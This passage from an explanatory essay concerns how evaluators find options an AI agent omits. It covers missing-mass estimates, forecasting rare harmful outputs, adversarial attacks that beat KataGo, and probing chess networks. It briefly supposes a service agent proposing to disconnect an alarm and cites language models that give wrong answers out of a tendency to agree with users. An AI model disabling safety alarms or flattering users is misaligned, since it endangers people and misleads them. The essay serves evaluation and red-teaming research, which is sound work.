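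The draws have to be independent, but as *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (2026) notes, the estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about how probability is spread over the kinds. If there are 100 equally likely kinds, for example, 200 draws will miss about 100 × 0.99²⁰⁰ = 13.4 of them, with a total probability of 13.4%. About 27 kinds will appear exactly once, so the estimate will be about 13.5%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested the estimate on this distribution and a much less even one, and it was close to the true figure on both.

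The estimate for plans depends on which plans count as the same kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to samples from language models and groups them by wording, so paraphrases count as different kinds and f₁ is too high. If four of the service agent's 12 rare plans were only restarts in unusual words, grouping them with the other restarts would lower the estimate to 4%. The engineers could also group plans too broadly. If they counted every patch as PATCH, a tested patch would never count as new.

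The same paper notes that its samples come in groups from different prompts, so their order is not random. If the engineers drew 100 plans with one prompt and then changed the prompt, the estimate might be close to zero just before many new kinds appeared.

The estimate also doesn't measure how many kinds remain or what they are worth. The unseen 6% could consist of 60 kinds with a probability of 0.1% each or 6,000 kinds with 0.001% each. They could all be useless, or one could be worth far more than anything the agent has proposed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* therefore measures missing value separately. It records how value changes as the number of items rises to 20, projects the trend further, and compares the projection with the observed values. The projection can't predict a single option that is far better than all earlier ones.

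The estimate's main limitation is that it applies only to the model that produced the sample. If the agent writes the same three plans repeatedly in 200 draws, the estimate is zero, even though the agent may have omitted both a rollback and a message to the owner. A low estimate therefore shows only that more draws from the same model are unlikely to help, although a high one does show that the candidates are incomplete.

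Evaluators can apply the same reasoning to situations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate from situations missing from a dataset to those with too few examples for reliable conclusions. If a tenth of the payment service's failures were of kinds that the engineers had tested fewer than five times, the engineers would know little about what the agent omits in those cases.

### Forecasting rare proposals

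If the engineers can name an option, they can forecast whether the agent will ever propose it, even if it never does so in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast harmful behaviors, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. For each of several hundred queries, they measured the probability that the model would produce the behavior. In most experiments they calculated this from the probabilities the model gave to a particular text, without waiting for the model to produce it. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability among many more queries.

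The prediction assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the engineers give the service agent descriptions of different failures and measure how likely it is to propose disconnecting the alarm.

| Number of failures | Highest probability of the proposal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
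| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The next two exponents are therefore about 2.7 and 1.8, which correspond to the percentages in the table.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The models they tested, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and evaluators can't use it to find options nobody has listed, because they have to describe what they are looking for.

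### Attacks on KataGo

A different search procedure may find options that neither the agent nor its evaluators would have thought of. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, had been in wide public use for about three years when Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

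The first version won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this and trained a second version, which lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one step of the program's search. It also won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with ten million visits per move. Yet amateurs can beat it, because it is good only at exploiting this weakness. A human expert who studied its games used the same strategy to win 14 of 15 games against a strong version of KataGo.

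KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new program based on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to test whether KataGo's type of network caused the vulnerability.

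| Defence | Result against the original attack | Games won by a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions | Defends well | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Defends well | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Loses 2.5% of games | 78% |

The defenders used 65,536 visits per move against the new attacks. All three attacks again captured a ring, with the stones arranged differently. Another new attack, which did not involve rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits.

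Training KataGo against a known attack protected it from that attack but not from close variants. Evaluators who add each failure they find to a reference set may have the same problem. The service agent's engineers could instead train a program to cause failures in their simulator that the agent handles badly, but they would still have to find out what the agent should have done.

### Whether KataGo overlooked the right moves or misjudged them

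KataGo can consider every legal move, so the moves that would have saved its ring of stones were always among its options. But its search may have given them too few visits. Wang and colleagues had a Go expert choose ten positions in which KataGo, using about 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of them. This doesn't show whether KataGo had overlooked those moves or misjudged them, because extra visits let a program both try more moves and follow each one further.

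Five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits were harder. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five. It probably did try the right moves. Under the selection formula described for Sampled MuZero, with c set to 1, an unvisited move with a policy probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 0.0001 × √10⁹, or about 3.2, after a billion visits. If values range from −1 to 1, no other move's value can be more than 2 higher, so the search must have tried this one. KataGo's settings may differ, but the right moves would need extremely low probabilities to remain untried in such a long search.

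KataGo may still have overlooked a later move that shows why the first one works. The strongest version of the attack captured the ring an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 for an earlier version.

KataGo's predictions also suggest misjudgement. It typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and its predictions often reflected the danger only one move before the capture. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognise. If a program evaluates its ring as safe, it has no reason to use a turn rescuing it, so its search will tend to neglect the rescuing move. The misjudgement then causes the omission, and pointing out the move would not help unless the program also learned to recognise the danger.

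### A team of different players

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) extended AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, to find solutions that a single player misses. They trained one network to act as ten players and gave nine of them an extra reward for reaching positions unlike those of the other players.

The team did better than its best single player on most of the puzzle sets. On a set of about 200 puzzles that chess programs find hard, the team solved about 16% more than its best player, counting a puzzle as solved if any member solved it. When rules chose one member's answer without seeing the solution, the gain was only about 9%, so the rules sometimes passed over a correct answer. On another set, Zahavy and colleagues gave the best player several attempts with different random choices. It still solved fewer puzzles than a team with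 the same number of attempts.

They also investigated why the original AlphaZero failed. It solved only 3.6% of a collection of 53 positions that confuse chess programs. After practising by playing games from these positions, without being told the answers, it solved 96.2%. The network could therefore learn the solutions, but its ordinary training had probably never led it to such positions.

In one of these positions, AlphaZero could draw by moving its king to any neighbouring white square. Before the practice games, its policy gave every legal move the same probability, so it didn't rank the right moves below the others. But its network predicted a win, and its search then predicted a loss. Zahavy and colleagues also describe a study by Hedinn Steingrimsson of positions that Leela failed to solve. In many cases, Leela had not explored the solution enough. In others, it found the correct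 move but misunderstood the position.

Searchers that differ in some ways can still share a weakness. Wang and colleagues trained the ring attack only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, programs that even the best human players almost never beat. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, KataGo and the vision transformer had all learned by playing against themselves. The service agent's engineers should therefore look for options by consulting people and models with different training, since ten copies of one model may all have the same gap. If one of these searchers suggests the backup provider, the engineers can add it to their reference set and test whether the agent would choose it.

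### Looking inside the network

A network's *activations*, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, may represent an option that the network never proposes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela, without the tree search that normally accompanies it. They trained a *probe*, a simple program that reads information from activations, to predict the best move two turns ahead. It was right 92% of the time in positions where Leela found a single best line of play. The activations for the squares involved in future moves also had an unusually strong effect on the network's choice, which suggests that the network uses this information.

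*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

Sandmann and colleagues also asked whether Leela's network sometimes finds the right move and then chooses a different one. The network has 15 layers, each of which revises the activations from the layer before. They applied the final move-choosing step to each layer's activations, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles that the network solved at some intermediate layer but got wrong in the end. In 97% of these, another part of the network rated the position after the correct move more highly than the one after the move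 the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues found that the network also represented the later moves of the solutions, and that these affected how likely it was to choose the correct first move. This suggests that the intermediate layers did not find the first moves merely by chance, which could have happened because some layers favour checks and many of the solutions begin with one. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, while the network usually chose a quiet move. When they altered the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The network had therefore represented many of these solutions and dropped them because its last layers favoured safer play.

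Showing that a network never represented an option is harder. In another set of puzzles, the same alteration also let the network solve 34.4% of those it had not solved at any layer. The information needed for these solutions may have been present in a form that the method couldn't read. Probes can also mislead by finding information that the network never uses, so evaluators also need to change the activations and see whether the agent's choice changes.

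In chess, the method can rank every legal move at every layer, so evaluators don't have to guess which moves to look for. A language model's last step, however, ranks possible next words, and a single word rarely identifies a plan. To look for a plan such as asking the owner, evaluators would probably have to train a probe on examples of it, so they must already have thought of the plan. They would also have to check that the probe detects the idea of *asking* the owner, not just the idea of the owner. For now, such methods seem more useful for explaining why an agent omits a known option than for discovering one that nobody has listed.

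### Silence in written reasoning

If the service agent writes out its reasoning before every action and never mentions the owner in 100 runs, that is some evidence that it never considered asking her. But it may have considered the idea and dropped it before writing anything down. A language model calculates each word through many layers, and in Leela's network, a solution can appear in the middle layers and disappear before the output. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which the middle layers of language models contained the correct answer, but the models gave a wrong one because of false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user. These studies tested answers to questions, so they don't show how often models drop whole plans this way.

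The engineers could look for signs in the agent's behavior of an option it never wrote down. They could run the agent from the same saved state, telling it in half the runs that the owner is on duty and in the other half that she is on a flight. If it restarts the service much more often when she is on a flight, the possibility of asking her may have influenced its choice even though it never wrote about it. The difference might also arise because the agent treats her absence as a sign that it should act quickly, so the engineers should run a comparison in which a colleague who knows nothing about the service is on the flight instead.
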